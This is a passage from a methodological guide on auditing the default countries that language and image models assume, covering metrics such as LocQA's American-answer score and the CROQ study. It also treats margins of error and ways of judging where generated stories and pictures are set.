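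The Korean and Russian effects are too large for labelling errors to explain. The averages are less certain, because a judge that is wrong on 5 per cent of responses could produce much of a 7 per cent score. Subtracting the baseline helps only if the judge makes the same errors with and without names. Questions about clothing and tradition invite a cultural answer, so the study doesn't show that a name would change which emergency number a model gives.

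A name can't substitute for every other kind of cue. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent models 14.8 million prompts that signalled an American user's race or gender through a name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. For race, different lists of names had nearly identical effects (a correlation of about 0.99). The effects of names and explicit statements correlated at 0.84, but those of dialect correlated with the other cues' effects at only 0.49. Some estimated differences between Black and White users changed direction depending on the cue. The study didn't test countries, but its results are a good reason to use several kinds of cue, as Miao and colleagues did.

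### How many outputs to collect

For independent outputs, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true share and n the number of outputs. If the true share is 60 per cent, 100 outputs give a margin of 9.6 points either way and 400 give 4.8.

Twenty images of each of 20 nouns are not 400 independent outputs. If a model sets nearly every barn in the United States, the twentieth picture of a barn adds almost nothing to the first. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

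design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of outputs per prompt and ρ measures how alike the outputs of one prompt are, where 0 means no more alike than outputs of different prompts and 1 means identical. Dividing the total number of outputs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent outputs. The table uses an invented ρ of 0.5 and a true share of 60 per cent.

| Design | Design effect | Equivalent independent outputs | Margin |
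|---|---|---|---|
| 20 nouns, 20 images each | 10.5 | 38 | 16 points |
| 100 nouns, 4 images each | 2.5 | 160 | 8 points |
| 400 nouns, 1 image each | 1 | 400 | 5 points |

All three designs cost the same number of images, so more nouns are a better buy than more pictures of each.

The auditor doesn't need to know ρ if she resamples over prompts. She draws 20 nouns at random from her list of 20, with replacement, so some come up more than once and others not at all. She keeps all the images for each noun she draws and recalculates the share. She repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results as her interval. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups of outputs in this way.

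In Wang and Suresh's study with no system prompt, switching from English to Chinese prompts raised the share of the American models' answers that assumed China by 42.5 percentage points. If the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 points either way. Wang and Suresh resampled both prompts and models 5,000 times and got an interval from 17 to 65 points, which is wide partly because they had only four American models.

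Resampling can't make up for a very small set of prompts. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for the related method of clustered standard errors, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against ordinary confidence intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points. The correction matters when the auditor wants to generalise beyond the prompts she tested. If she only wants to know where a model puts "a house", she can use the simple formula on 400 houses. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) similarly notes that, for groups of related questions, the right margin of error falls between the two extremes, depending on how closely the scores in a group agree.

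### Settings to report and signs of a bad set

The audit report should give the exact model version, the date, the temperature and other sampling settings, the system prompt, the type of account and the network location. Without them nobody can repeat the audit or tell a change in the model from a change in the method.

Temperature matters most when an audit measures shares, since at zero a hundred outputs show little more than the most likely answer. Miao and colleagues used zero, which suits a test of accuracy, while Veselovsky and colleagues raised it to 1 for stories. Pawar and colleagues ran their models at temperatures from 0.6 to 0.8, so some of the differences between those models may come from temperature.

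The account should be new, with no name and no stored memories. Running the prompts from servers in two countries will show whether the service uses the network location. Wang and Suresh fixed the temperature at 0.1 for every model, but caution that a provider may add instructions or localization that an outside auditor can't see. Their results therefore apply to the services as deployed, and an auditor who works through a company's interface should limit her claims to the same scope.

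Several signs suggest that the fault lies in the prompts:

- People who see only the prompts can guess the intended country.
- Changing "color" to "colour" changes the result.
- The model also gets the versions that name a country wrong.
- A question presupposes something that only some countries have. LocQA asks how many terms the prime minister can serve, which excludes the United States before the model answers.
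- The share of answers without a usable place differs greatly between models. In LocQA it ran from 5 to 51 per cent, so a comparison of two models may rest on different questions.
- Removing one prompt or topic reverses the finding. Wang and Suresh left out each topic area in turn, and the effect of language kept its direction every time.

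## Auditing text outputs

Two studies from April 2026 asked language models questions that name no country, in many languages, and found different default countries. Mor-Lan and colleagues used LocQA and found that models lean towards the United States. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues used Culture-Related Open Questions (CROQ) and found that Japan was the most common country in the replies, after excluding countries where the prompt's language is official.

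### LocQA and its score for American answers

LocQA has 44 questions in 12 languages, with correct answers for 49 locales. A locale is a combination of a language and a country, so the United States counts once for English and once for Spanish. Sixteen bilingual annotators translated the questions and looked up the 2,156 answers, and a second annotator checked each one. The researchers sent every question to 32 models, once in each language and with no instructions. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, as well as open models such as DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and Falcon 3.

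A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each reply next to a list that held the American answer and the answers for that language's locales. It marked which answers on the list the reply gave as correct. The score for American answers, B_US, is the difference between two shares:

B_US = observed share − expected share

The observed share is the proportion of questions whose replies include the American answer. The expected share is how often the American answer would turn up if the model picked one of the language's locales at random for each question. This share can be well above zero, because many countries have the same answer as the United States. B_US is calculated separately for each of the 11 languages other than English, then averaged, so Spanish, with 20 locales, counts no more than Hebrew, with one.

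Suppose a model is tested on two questions in an invented language with four locales. The American answer is correct in one locale for the first question and in none for the second. The model gives the American answer to the first question only, so the observed share is 0.50. That answer is correct for one of the eight combinations of question and locale, so the expected share is 0.125. B_US is 0.50 − 0.125 = 0.375.

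That score doesn't prove that the model assumed the United States. It may have assumed the one other locale that has the same answer. For example, a model that always answers Spanish questions for Mexico would give 911, which is the emergency number in both countries. The expected share corrects for this overlap only if the model is equally likely to assume each locale. A preference for a large country whose answers often match the American ones therefore raises B_US.

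The American answer was correct for 26 per cent of the combinations of question and locale, but it appeared in 50 per cent of replies across the 32 models. The average B_US was therefore 0.24, out of a possible 0.74. Scores ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4, and among open models the instruction-tuned versions scored higher than their base versions.

### Assuming the United States or just mentioning it

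Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted the replies that involve the United States into five kinds. The table uses "replacement" for the kind they call "erasure", because Schwöbel and colleagues use "erasure" for countries that appear too rarely. The percentages are averages over the models, and the figure for valid overlap is the 50 per cent minus the other figures.

| Kind of reply | What the model does | Share of replies |
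|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Gives a correct local answer and adds the American one | 17.5% |
| Valid overlap | Gives a local answer that happens to match the American one | about 16% |
| Selection | Picks the option that matches the United States when several locales share the language | 8.7% |
| Replacement | Gives the American answer instead of the local one | 6.5% |
| Framing | Explains the local answer by comparing it with the United States | 1.4% |

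Replacement is plainly wrong for everyone who might ask the question. Selection is wrong for some of them, such as a Spaniard who gets 911. Intrusion gives the user the right answer with some clutter, yet it accounts for most of the average score. If replies with intrusions didn't count, the American answer would appear in 32.5 per cent of replies instead of 50, and the average B_US would fall from 0.24 to about 0.065.

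B_US therefore doesn't distinguish between assuming that the user is American and listing answers for several countries. Suppose a model responds to the first invented question by listing the answers for all four locales. One of those locales shares the American answer, so the reply counts as much as one that gives only the American answer. Teaching a model to cover several countries may raise its B_US while making it more useful abroad.

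It's still fair to ask why so many of these lists include the United States, since a Korean who wants her own country's phone code needs the American one no more than the French one. But LocQA can't show that models favour the United States over other foreign countries, because the judge's list contains no other foreign answers. When a model gives the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan, the audit records only the Korean and American codes.

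*WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of how models answer people seeking information, has a scoring rule that separates the two habits better. The scorer first checks whether the question contains a cue to the country, such as "Medicare" or "NHS". If it doesn't, the scorer looks for signs of an American default, such as treating the Internal Revenue Service as the main authority or dollar amounts as universal norms. A reply with such signs still passes if it prominently labels the information as specific to the United States or tells the user to check local rules. But like B_US, the rule can't detect a default to any other country.

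### How far to trust the judge

The researchers checked 80 of the judge's decisions by hand and agreed with 92 per cent of them. With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 85 and 97 per cent, and the sample contains fewer than seven decisions per language. Even so, judging errors are unlikely to explain the main result. If the judge is wrong 8 per cent of the time and every error adds an American answer, errors would account for only a third of the 24-point gap. The 1.4 per cent rate for framing is far below the error rate, so we can conclude little from it.

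The researchers also repeated the evaluation with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.99 for B_US and 0.85 for framing. The choice of judge therefore hardly matters for B_US, but both judges worked from the same list of answers and had the same blind spot for other countries.

Among the instruction-tuned models, 18.2 per cent of replies gave no answer from the judge's list, ranging from 11.3 per cent in English to 27.8 per cent in Hebrew. Some of these replies refuse, or explain that the answer depends on the country without giving one. Under the judge's instructions, a Hebrew reply that gave only the German answer would also be counted in this group, so the rate does not separate defaults to a third country from replies with no answer.

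Replies without a match lower B_US, because a reply with no definite answer can't give the American one. Models with more matched replies scored higher (correlation 0.80). The researchers therefore recalculated the scores using only matched replies. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the old one, so the broad order of the models stayed the same. A small difference between two models may only reflect how often each gives a definite answer.

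### Which countries win within a language

The second LocQA metric, B_R, compares the locales that share a language:

B_R = locale's observed share of matches / locale's expected share of matches

A reply matches a locale if it contains an answer valid there, and it can match several locales at once. The expected share is again what a model would produce by picking locales at random, so B_R is a representation ratio whose reference gives every locale the same chance.

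Suppose a language has three locales, A, B and C, and the test has one question, to which A and B share an answer. A model that picks locales at random gives the shared answer two times in three, and each time it scores a match for both A and B. Out of every five matches, A and B get two each and C gets one, so their expected shares are 40, 40 and 20 per cent.

| What the model does | B_R for A | B_R for B | B_R for C |
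|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a locale at random | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always gives the shared answer | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Lists both answers | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.67 |

In the last row, a model that lists both answers covers all three locales, yet C seems overrepresented because its answer is unusual. Lists distort both B_R and B_US, so an auditor should report how many replies contain more than one answer.

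In the eight languages with more than one locale, the models favoured large and Western countries. In Spanish, they overrepresented the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina, and underrepresented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. They favoured France over Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo in French, and the United States over South Africa, New Zealand and Australia in English.

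The researchers then compared each locale's average B_R with its number of speakers. The logarithm of that number explained 41 per cent of the variation, and the number itself only 14 per cent. On the logarithmic fit, a locale with ten times as many speakers as another scores 0.19 higher. More than half of the variation remains unexplained, and the researchers didn't test whether wealth or the amount of text each country publishes online accounts for any of it.

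They describe the models as "demographic probability engines" that effectively erase smaller countries. With a different reference, the same numbers would support nearly the opposite conclusion. For example, if a locale with 100 million speakers has a B_R of 1.10, the fit predicts a B_R of 0.91 for a locale with 10 million. The small locale would then appear about 83 per cent as often as the large one, with a tenth of the speakers. An auditor who used the number of speakers as the reference would conclude that the small locale appears too often.

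### Topics, and what happens when the prompt names the country

B_US varied widely by topic. For the instruction-tuned models it was 0.30 for questions about the state and country, 0.23 for language, 0.20 for holidays and the calendar, 0.07 for leisure and culture, and 0.05 for law. The score for law is low partly because the American answer to legal questions is often also correct locally, which limits the score to at most 0.46. The published list has only three questions each for law and for leisure and culture, so a different choice of questions could easily change the order.

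The language score needs to be interpreted differently because its questions cover things like the first letter of the alphabet and the usual word order in a sentence. If a model is asked in Hebrew and answers about English, B_US counts the answer as American, though the model may have defaulted to English without assuming any country.

To find out whether the American answers came from ignorance of other countries, the researchers also asked every question with the locale named. They counted how many of the mistakes gave the American answer. More accurate models gave the American answer in a larger share of their mistakes. The correlation was 0.49 across all the models and 0.64 among those that got more than 70 per cent right.

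Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that the American default is persistent and that making models larger will not be enough to remove it. However, their figure is the share of a model's mistakes that are American answers, and better models make fewer mistakes. Suppose one model is right 70 per cent of the time and 20 per cent of its mistakes are American answers. It wrongly gives the American answer in 6 per cent of replies. Another model is right 90 per cent of the time and 40 per cent of its mistakes are American answers. Although its share is twice as high, it wrongly gives the American answer in only 4 per cent of replies.

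### CROQ and the popularity of Japan

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tested which place a model chooses when it has to choose one. Their 1,320 questions cover 66 subjects, including mythology, etiquette and trade, with 20 questions on each. Examples are "What traditional dances exist?" and "What rivers influence settlements?" They machine-translated the questions into 23 more languages and corrected the translations, for a total of 31,680 questions. In each prompt, they also told the model to be brief and to choose the place itself.

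The paper tests the full set of prompts on eight models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Command R, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Maverick, Magistral Small and Qwen3-Next 80B. It calls them frontier models, but several are the small, cheap versions in their families. GPT-4o mini also acted as the judge, listing up to five places for each reply. It could record any country because it wasn't limited to a prepared list.

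The judge named the right country in 98 per cent of the 264 replies that the researchers checked by hand. This figure may be slightly high, because they tried three sets of instructions for the judge on the same replies and kept the best. The replies were all in English, Spanish, Catalan or Basque, so the judge's accuracy in the other 20 languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Assamese, is unknown.

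The language of the prompt had the most influence on the choice of country. In 43 to 78 per cent of replies, depending on the model, the country was one where that language is official. The table lists this share as "own countries", followed by the number of replies with no place and the number of times each model mentioned Japan and the United States as foreign countries.

| Model | Own countries | No place | Japan | United States |
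|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 1,136 | 811 | 944 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 2,485 | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 71% | 1,502 | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69% | 877 | 2,104 | 1,006 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 887 | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 2,063 | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,853 | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Command R | 43% | 4,815 | 936 | 2,064 |

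Japan leads for five models and the United States for two, and Gemini is an exact tie. The paper's text says in one place that six models prefer Japan and in another that five do. Six is correct only if the tie is counted for Japan. Command R's share of own countries is low partly because many of its replies name no place. Among those that do, the share is 51 per cent.

The title *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* overstates the effect the paper reports. In 253,440 replies, the eight models mentioned Japan as a foreign country 13,261 times, or about 5 times per 100 replies, compared with 9,518 times, or about 4 per 100, for the United States.

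Japan's lead over the United States depends on how the researchers counted. They list English as an official language of the United States, so they exclude mentions of the United States in reply to English prompts from the foreign total. They still count mentions of Japan in reply to those prompts, and these number 2,893, equal to 77 per cent of Japan's lead. Across the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, Japan was ahead of the United States in 11 and behind it in the rest.

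Japan's popularity is clearest in English. Replies to English prompts mentioned Japan 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times, even though the models were free to choose an English-speaking country. Replies in Chinese, Russian and Korean also mentioned Japan more than a thousand times each. In Hausa, Amharic and Assamese, Japan and the United States together had between 94 and 149 mentions, because the models nearly always chose a country where people speak the language or named no place. Models mentioned more countries in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

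The order of countries also varied by topic. The United States led Japan on geography and the economy, and Japan fell to third or fourth place on politics and history. Some countries stood out on a single subject, such as Greece on beliefs, China on politics, France on history and South Korea on media and entertainment. These look like the examples a well-read person might offer in conversation, but they don't meet the needs of a user who asks about her own town's traditional dances.

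To summarise how evenly a model spreads its choices, the researchers used normalized entropy. The usual formula is

normalized entropy = −Σ p ln p / ln k

where p is each country's share of the mentions and k is the number of countries. Equal shares give a score of 1, and a model that always picks the same country scores 0. With four countries at 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, the score is about 0.68. Averaged over the 24 languages, the models ranged from 0.40 for GPT-4o mini and Qwen to 0.59 for Command R. Averaged over the models, English scored 0.69 and Hausa only 0.10.

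Entropy doesn't show which country dominates, so a model that names Japan in 70 per cent of its outputs can get the same score as one that names Honduras in 70 per cent. Command R had the most even spread of the eight models and also the most mentions of the United States. An auditor should therefore report the entropy next to the list of leading countries.

### Why the two audits found different countries

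LocQA's judge is part of the explanation, because it could recognise only local and American answers. The audit could therefore have found a Japanese default only in replies to Japanese prompts, where Japan is the local answer. The B_US results show that the American answer appears more often than overlap would explain, but not that the United States is the most common foreign country in the answers.

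Telling a model to choose a place also affects the results, because it encourages the model to pick an interesting example. A model answering LocQA questions can instead list three countries or explain that the answer varies, and many do.

The subject of the questions probably matters more than whether models must give a single answer or which countries an annotator can record. Wang and Suresh asked models legal and administrative questions, told them to give a single answer, and let their human annotator record any country. With English prompts, the four American models chose the United States in 69.6 per cent of replies and the three Chinese models in 81.1 per cent. The American models chose a country other than the United States or China in 21.2 per cent. In CROQ, with English prompts and a similar demand to commit, models chose Japan most often. Models seem to answer questions about taxes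 or public services with a country whose rules might apply to the user, and questions about dances or legends with a country famous for them.

This comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the two studies used different sets of models and different wording. Of the eight models that answered CROQ in all 24 languages, only Gemini 2.5 Flash appears under the same name in LocQA. A researcher could run a controlled test by putting both sets of questions to the same models, with and without the instruction to choose a place, and using a judge that can record any country.

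Smaller tests also suggest that the default depends on the subject. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared metaphors that models wrote with no culture named against metaphors written for the United States and for other cultures. It measured how close they were in meaning by turning each text into a list of numbers. For time and death, the metaphors with no culture named were closer to the American ones than to those of some other cultures. For freedom and success, they were sometimes closer to another culture's than to the American ones. The study found no culture that the models consistently favoured.

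### Results for newer models

CROQ's eight models date from 2024 and 2025, and LocQA's newest are from late 2025. Wang and Suresh tested some more recent models. Averaged over their three system prompts, Gemini 3 Flash assumed the United States in 53.9 per cent of its replies to English prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 43.3 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 25.0 per cent. The older and much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in 49.4 per cent. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash is too large for a single default rate to describe current models well.

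When the prompts were in Chinese, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never assumed the United States, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 0.6 per cent of replies. LocQA's results would suggest more American answers outside English. The difference may come partly from how the studies label replies. Wang and Suresh record the country a reply mainly relies on, so a passing American example doesn't count, and they put replies that compare several countries without choosing one in a separate category.

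With no system prompt, 35.0 per cent of the American models' replies to English prompts and 61.1 per cent of the Chinese models' compared several countries. An auditor who reports only which countries the models chose would miss the Chinese models' most common response.

Human labels avoid the risk that a judge model's geographic assumptions will skew the labels, but people also disagree. In Wang and Suresh's study, a second annotator relabelled 150 replies and agreed with the first on 83.3 per cent of them. Both studies that used judge models report higher agreement, but on different tasks. Deciding which country a reply mainly relies on is harder than finding a country's name in it.

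### Where generated stories take place

Stories should be a good test of geographic defaults, because the writer has to put the characters somewhere. But none of the main studies of generated stories reports how often models choose each country when the prompt leaves the setting open.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected the largest set of stories written without any guidance for *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*. They gave five versions of the request "Write a story" to GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, OLMo 7B Thinking and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which produced 20,000 stories in English. A lighthouse appears in 51.2 per cent of the stories, and the next most common locations are a village and an attic. An audit that records each story's country could easily leave many entries blank, since most of the world's coasts have lighthouses and the word alone doesn't identify a country.

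Characters' names are also weak evidence of where a story is set. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite uses "Elias" most often, GPT-5.4-Mini uses "Mara" and OLMo uses "Elara". The name depends more on which model wrote the story than on where it takes place. An auditor who assigned countries by first name would get a different default for each model, and most of the difference would be meaningless.

Stories contain little geographic evidence even when the prompt names a country. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026) asked five models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini, two Llama models and Gemma 3 12B) for children's stories for 193 nationalities. They trained a classifier to guess the nationality from the text, then removed the words most closely tied to each country. The classifier could no longer tell the nationalities apart after they had removed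 only 9 to 17 per cent of the vocabulary. If a model leaves out those few words when the prompt doesn't name a country, a labeller has almost no evidence for assigning one.

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, found similar uniformity in stories by GPT-4o mini. They generated 50 stories for each of 236 countries, and in most of those they read closely, someone in a small town or village brings the community together, often through a festival. One difference that could help an auditor is that the American stories took place in "small towns" and rarely used the word "village", which was common elsewhere. Rettberg and Wigers also generated 50 stories without specifying a nationality to see the default, but their analysis concentrates on the stories for named countries. All the stories are public, so anyone could label the 50 with no nationality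 specified. The result would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way and would apply to only one model and one prompt.

*How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the subject of setting. It compares 8,000 stories by GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Mistral 3.2 and Gemma 3 with published fiction in English and German, and classifies how each sentence uses space, for example whether a character moves through a room or senses its mood. In the openings of GPT-4.1's English stories, about 47 per cent of sentences described space through mood and the senses, against about 19 per cent in the human ones. Such descriptions rarely identify a country. The stories can't show a geographic default, because each prompt included the first sentence of a real book, which may already name a place.

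Professional writers who tried the script-writing assistant in *Fabula* (2026) reported that it made characters white and middle class and gave them Western names when the writers deliberately left such details out. These are remarks from individual writers, without counts, and they concern social group more than place. But they suggest that a labeller should check surnames, jobs, schools and food as well as named locations.

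An audit of settings would need a labelling rule that allows "no identifiable country" for stories such as one about a lighthouse on an unnamed coast, and requires labellers to quote the words that support any other choice. The results should begin with the share of stories that have no identifiable country. If 80 per cent of stories have no country and 15 per cent take place in the United States, then three-quarters of the stories with a country are American, but reporting only that figure would hide that most stories have no country. Labellers in several countries would help with less obvious cases, because a reader in Ohio may not notice that a yellow school bus and a county sheriff suggest an American setting.

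## Auditing image outputs

Generated pictures give an auditor more evidence of place than most generated stories do, because a story can take place on an unnamed coast, but a picture of a house has to show walls, a roof and the ground outside. That evidence is still hard to turn into a count of countries, because few kinds of wall or roof exist in only one. Researchers have mostly instead asked residents whether the pictures look like home, compared the pictures with real photographs, used a vision model to answer questions about visible details, or measured how similar pictures of one place are to pictures of another.

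Each method can measure a default only when the prompt names no place. If the prompt is "a house in Kenya", the method measures how the model depicts Kenya.

### Asking residents

Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, asked 540 people in 27 countries to rate pictures by DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. The prompts used ten common nouns: city, beach, house, festival, road, dress, flag, park, wedding and kitchen. Half of the prompts named only the noun, and the other half asked for a "typical" example in the rater's own country. Each person rated 80 pictures from 1 to 5 on how well they reflected that person's surroundings. The researchers added trick questions, such as a picture of mangoes described as apples, and discarded the answers of anyone who failed them.

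The table gives the average scores for both models together. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Country of the raters | No country in the prompt | Own country in the prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 | 0.19 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 | 0.50 |
| Canada | 2.82 | 3.62 | 0.80 |
| South Africa | 2.74 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| United Kingdom | 2.65 | 3.82 | 1.17 |
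| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 | 1.60 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 | 1.49 |
| Average of all 27 | 2.39 | 3.49 | 1.10 |

When the prompt named no country, the pictures best matched the United States, then India, and no other country scored above 3. The order of the top two is uncertain because DALL-E 2's pictures alone scored higher in India (3.44) than in the United States (3.24). The pattern was clearest for DALL-E 2's houses, which averaged 3.95 in the United States and Canada and 2.09 elsewhere. Naming the country in the prompt raised DALL-E 2's average score by 1.44 points and Stable Diffusion's by 0.75.

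People in some countries may give higher ratings than people in others. The gain from naming the country in the prompt helps check for this, because the same people rated both kinds of picture. The United States has by far the smallest gain, so the pictures from open prompts were already nearly as American as those from prompts that named the country. A small gain can also mean that the pictures of the named country were poor, which may be the case for South Africa.

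The study's main weakness is that its panel included few people from developing countries. The researchers approached people in 88 countries but got only three responses from Kenya, two from Nigeria, one from Pakistan and none from Egypt or Vietnam. South Africa is the only African country in the results. The researchers found no correlation between a country's score and its income per person, but suspect that a panel with more developing countries might have shown one.

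Each rater also saw only two open-prompt pictures of each noun from each model, so one unusual picture of a wedding could change the result, however many people rated it. For Stable Diffusion's open prompts, ratings of local fit had a correlation of 0.62 with ratings of realism, so a picture of a house may have scored lower on local fit because it was badly drawn.

An auditor also can't calculate a representation ratio from the ratings, because a beach can look like home to people in a dozen countries and the scores don't add up to 100 per cent. An auditor who repeats the study could include real photographs from each rater's country to learn what score a local house gets.

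Basu and colleagues tried to replace the resident raters with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. CLIP gave pictures higher scores for matching a country when the prompt had named that country. But in choosing the more representative of two pictures, it agreed with the residents 52.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The wording of the question affects how much raters from different countries agree. *Jury Duty* (2026) tested raters from different cultures on pairs of pictures that differed only in a cultural cue. The raters agreed about what the pictures showed, but their evaluations had a correlation of −0.12. An auditor should therefore ask whether a house looks like the ones nearby, not whether the picture is good.

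### Comparing with real photographs

A network trained on images can turn each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar pictures close together, like points on a map. The auditor does this for the generated pictures and for a reference set of real photographs. She then draws a sphere around each real photograph, just large enough to reach, say, its third-nearest real neighbour. Three measures follow from this:

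- Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall inside at least one sphere. It measures realism.
- Coverage is the share of real photographs whose sphere contains at least one generated picture. It measures diversity.
- Recall also measures diversity, but the spheres surround the generated pictures. It is the share of real photographs that fall inside one.

In an invented example, a country's reference set has 60 photographs of brick houses and 40 of concrete ones. A model generates 100 images of brick houses, of which 90 are convincing. Precision is 90 per cent, but coverage can't exceed 60 per cent, because the model never generates a concrete house.

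*DIG In* (Hall, Ross and colleagues, 2023) uses coverage instead of recall because strange generated images can distort recall. When a few bizarre houses lie far from each other in feature space, recall draws huge spheres around them, which may contain real photographs that look nothing like the houses.

Besides precision and coverage, the DIG (Disparities in Image Generation) method measures consistency, which is whether the picture contains the object in the prompt. It measures consistency with CLIPScore, the similarity between CLIP's embedding of the picture and its embedding of the object's name. The reported score for each object is the tenth percentile, because the lowest scores reveal pictures where the object is missing.

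DIG tested five models from 2023 or earlier, mainly against GeoDE, a set of photographs that residents of six world regions took of everyday objects. The balanced set had 180 photographs of each of 27 objects per region. When the prompt named only the object, precision and coverage were similar for all regions. This seems to contradict the residents in Basu and colleagues' 2023 study, who found the pictures much more American than Greek or Japanese. The choice of objects may explain some of the difference, since a bag or a dog varies less between countries than a house or a wedding. The embeddings may also miss geographic differences. Basu and colleagues used five other networks to predict residents' ratings from the most similar rated picture, and the predictions were worse than guessing 3 every time. DIG's result for prompts that name only the object is therefore weak evidence that the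 models had no geographic default.

When the prompt named a region, pictures of Africa, West Asia and East Asia tended to have lower precision and coverage than pictures of Europe and the Americas. Cars "in Africa" were almost all boxy SUVs in rural or desert-like settings, which are rare in the photographs. Most models produced more varied pictures when the prompt named a country instead of a region. An older version of Stable Diffusion did better than two newer ones, perhaps because the developers trained the newer ones further on attractive pictures.

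The result can depend on which photographs the auditor uses. Naming the region lowered the scores for Africa against GeoDE but raised them against DollarStreet, a collection that deliberately includes poor and remote homes. The researchers used the same models for both comparisons but generated separate pictures for each, with a different mix of objects. They suggest that DollarStreet's photographs are more like the models' stereotyped pictures of Africa. An auditor therefore needs to know how the photographers chose their subjects.

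In *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models*, Sureddy, Padalia and colleagues (2024) scored objects and backgrounds separately. They used a segmentation model to outline the object, then calculated embeddings with either the background or the object masked. In images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, coverage of backgrounds was twice as high for the best region, Southeast Asia, as for the worst, Africa. For objects the ratio was only 1.2. More than 90 per cent of the cars generated for Africa were dirty and rusty, and none was a red sedan. The backgrounds rarely included plain concrete or an ordinary unmarked building. Cooking pots generated for Europe often stood outdoors against brick walls.

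Changing "car in Europe" to "European car" raised background coverage by 52 per cent for the worst region and 20 per cent on average, while average background realism fell by 3 per cent. The researchers suggest that a model may treat "in Europe" as an instruction to show the location. An auditor who compares open prompts with prompts that name a country should try both wordings, or she may mistake added scenery for a difference in the object itself.

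All of Sureddy and colleagues' prompts name a region, so their results concern how models depict named regions. Part of *Where Do Images Come From?* also concerns depiction. Basu and colleagues generated 250 pictures for each object and country and measured precision and recall. They found that generated Indian cars tended to be old and dilapidated, while the cars in real photographs were much more varied.

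### Asking a vision model about visible details

Precision and coverage don't show what is wrong with a set of pictures. *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead asks a vision model specific questions about the pictures, such as what the walls are made of. The study used four open models (three versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1-dev) to generate 160,000 pictures from prompts such as "a photo of a house in Nigeria", covering ten objects and 16 countries.

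GeoDiv has two scores. The Visual Diversity Index measures how much the object and its background vary. Language models write the questions and possible answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answers them for each picture, after checking that the detail is visible. It can choose several answers or "none of the above". The score for each question is

diversity = (e^H − 1) / (k − 1)

where H is the entropy of the answers and k is the number of possible answers. It is 0 if every picture gets the same answer and 1 if all answers are equally common. With four answers at 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent, it is 0.52. The same shares have a normalized entropy of 0.68, so an auditor shouldn't compare the two kinds of score.

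The Socio-Economic Visual Index covers signs of wealth and poverty. The vision model rates affluence from 1 (impoverished) to 5 (luxury) and maintenance from 1 (severely damaged) to 5 (excellent). The researchers report the average ratings and how widely they vary.

Across the four models, 77 per cent of the car pictures for Nigeria had a dirt or gravel road in the background, while 85 per cent of those for the United States had a paved one. Stable Diffusion 3.5 made 99 per cent of Egyptian houses stone and 88 per cent of British houses brick. Much of Cairo's housing is brick and concrete, so the Egyptian figure is almost certainly too high, while the British one may be about right. Dense buildings filled the background in 57 per cent of the pictures for India and 17 per cent of those for the United Arab Emirates.

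Images of India, Nigeria and Colombia looked the poorest, with average ratings of 2.31 for affluence and 3.34 for maintenance. Images of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom looked the richest, with averages of 3.53 and 4.30. FLUX.1 showed less of this pattern because it made almost everything look polished. It had the highest average ratings (3.82 and 4.73) but the least variety overall. Stable Diffusion 2.1, the oldest model, had the most variety.

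Accurate pictures can have a low diversity score. If nearly all of a country's roads are paved, accurate pictures of them will score close to 0. The researchers therefore scored GeoDE's photographs in the same way for comparison. Objects scored 0.60 in the real photographs and 0.44 in the generated pictures, while backgrounds scored 0.42 and 0.31. Some of the generated pictures also had the wrong setting. In GeoDE, 96 per cent of cooking pots were indoors, compared with fewer than 1 per cent in Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures.

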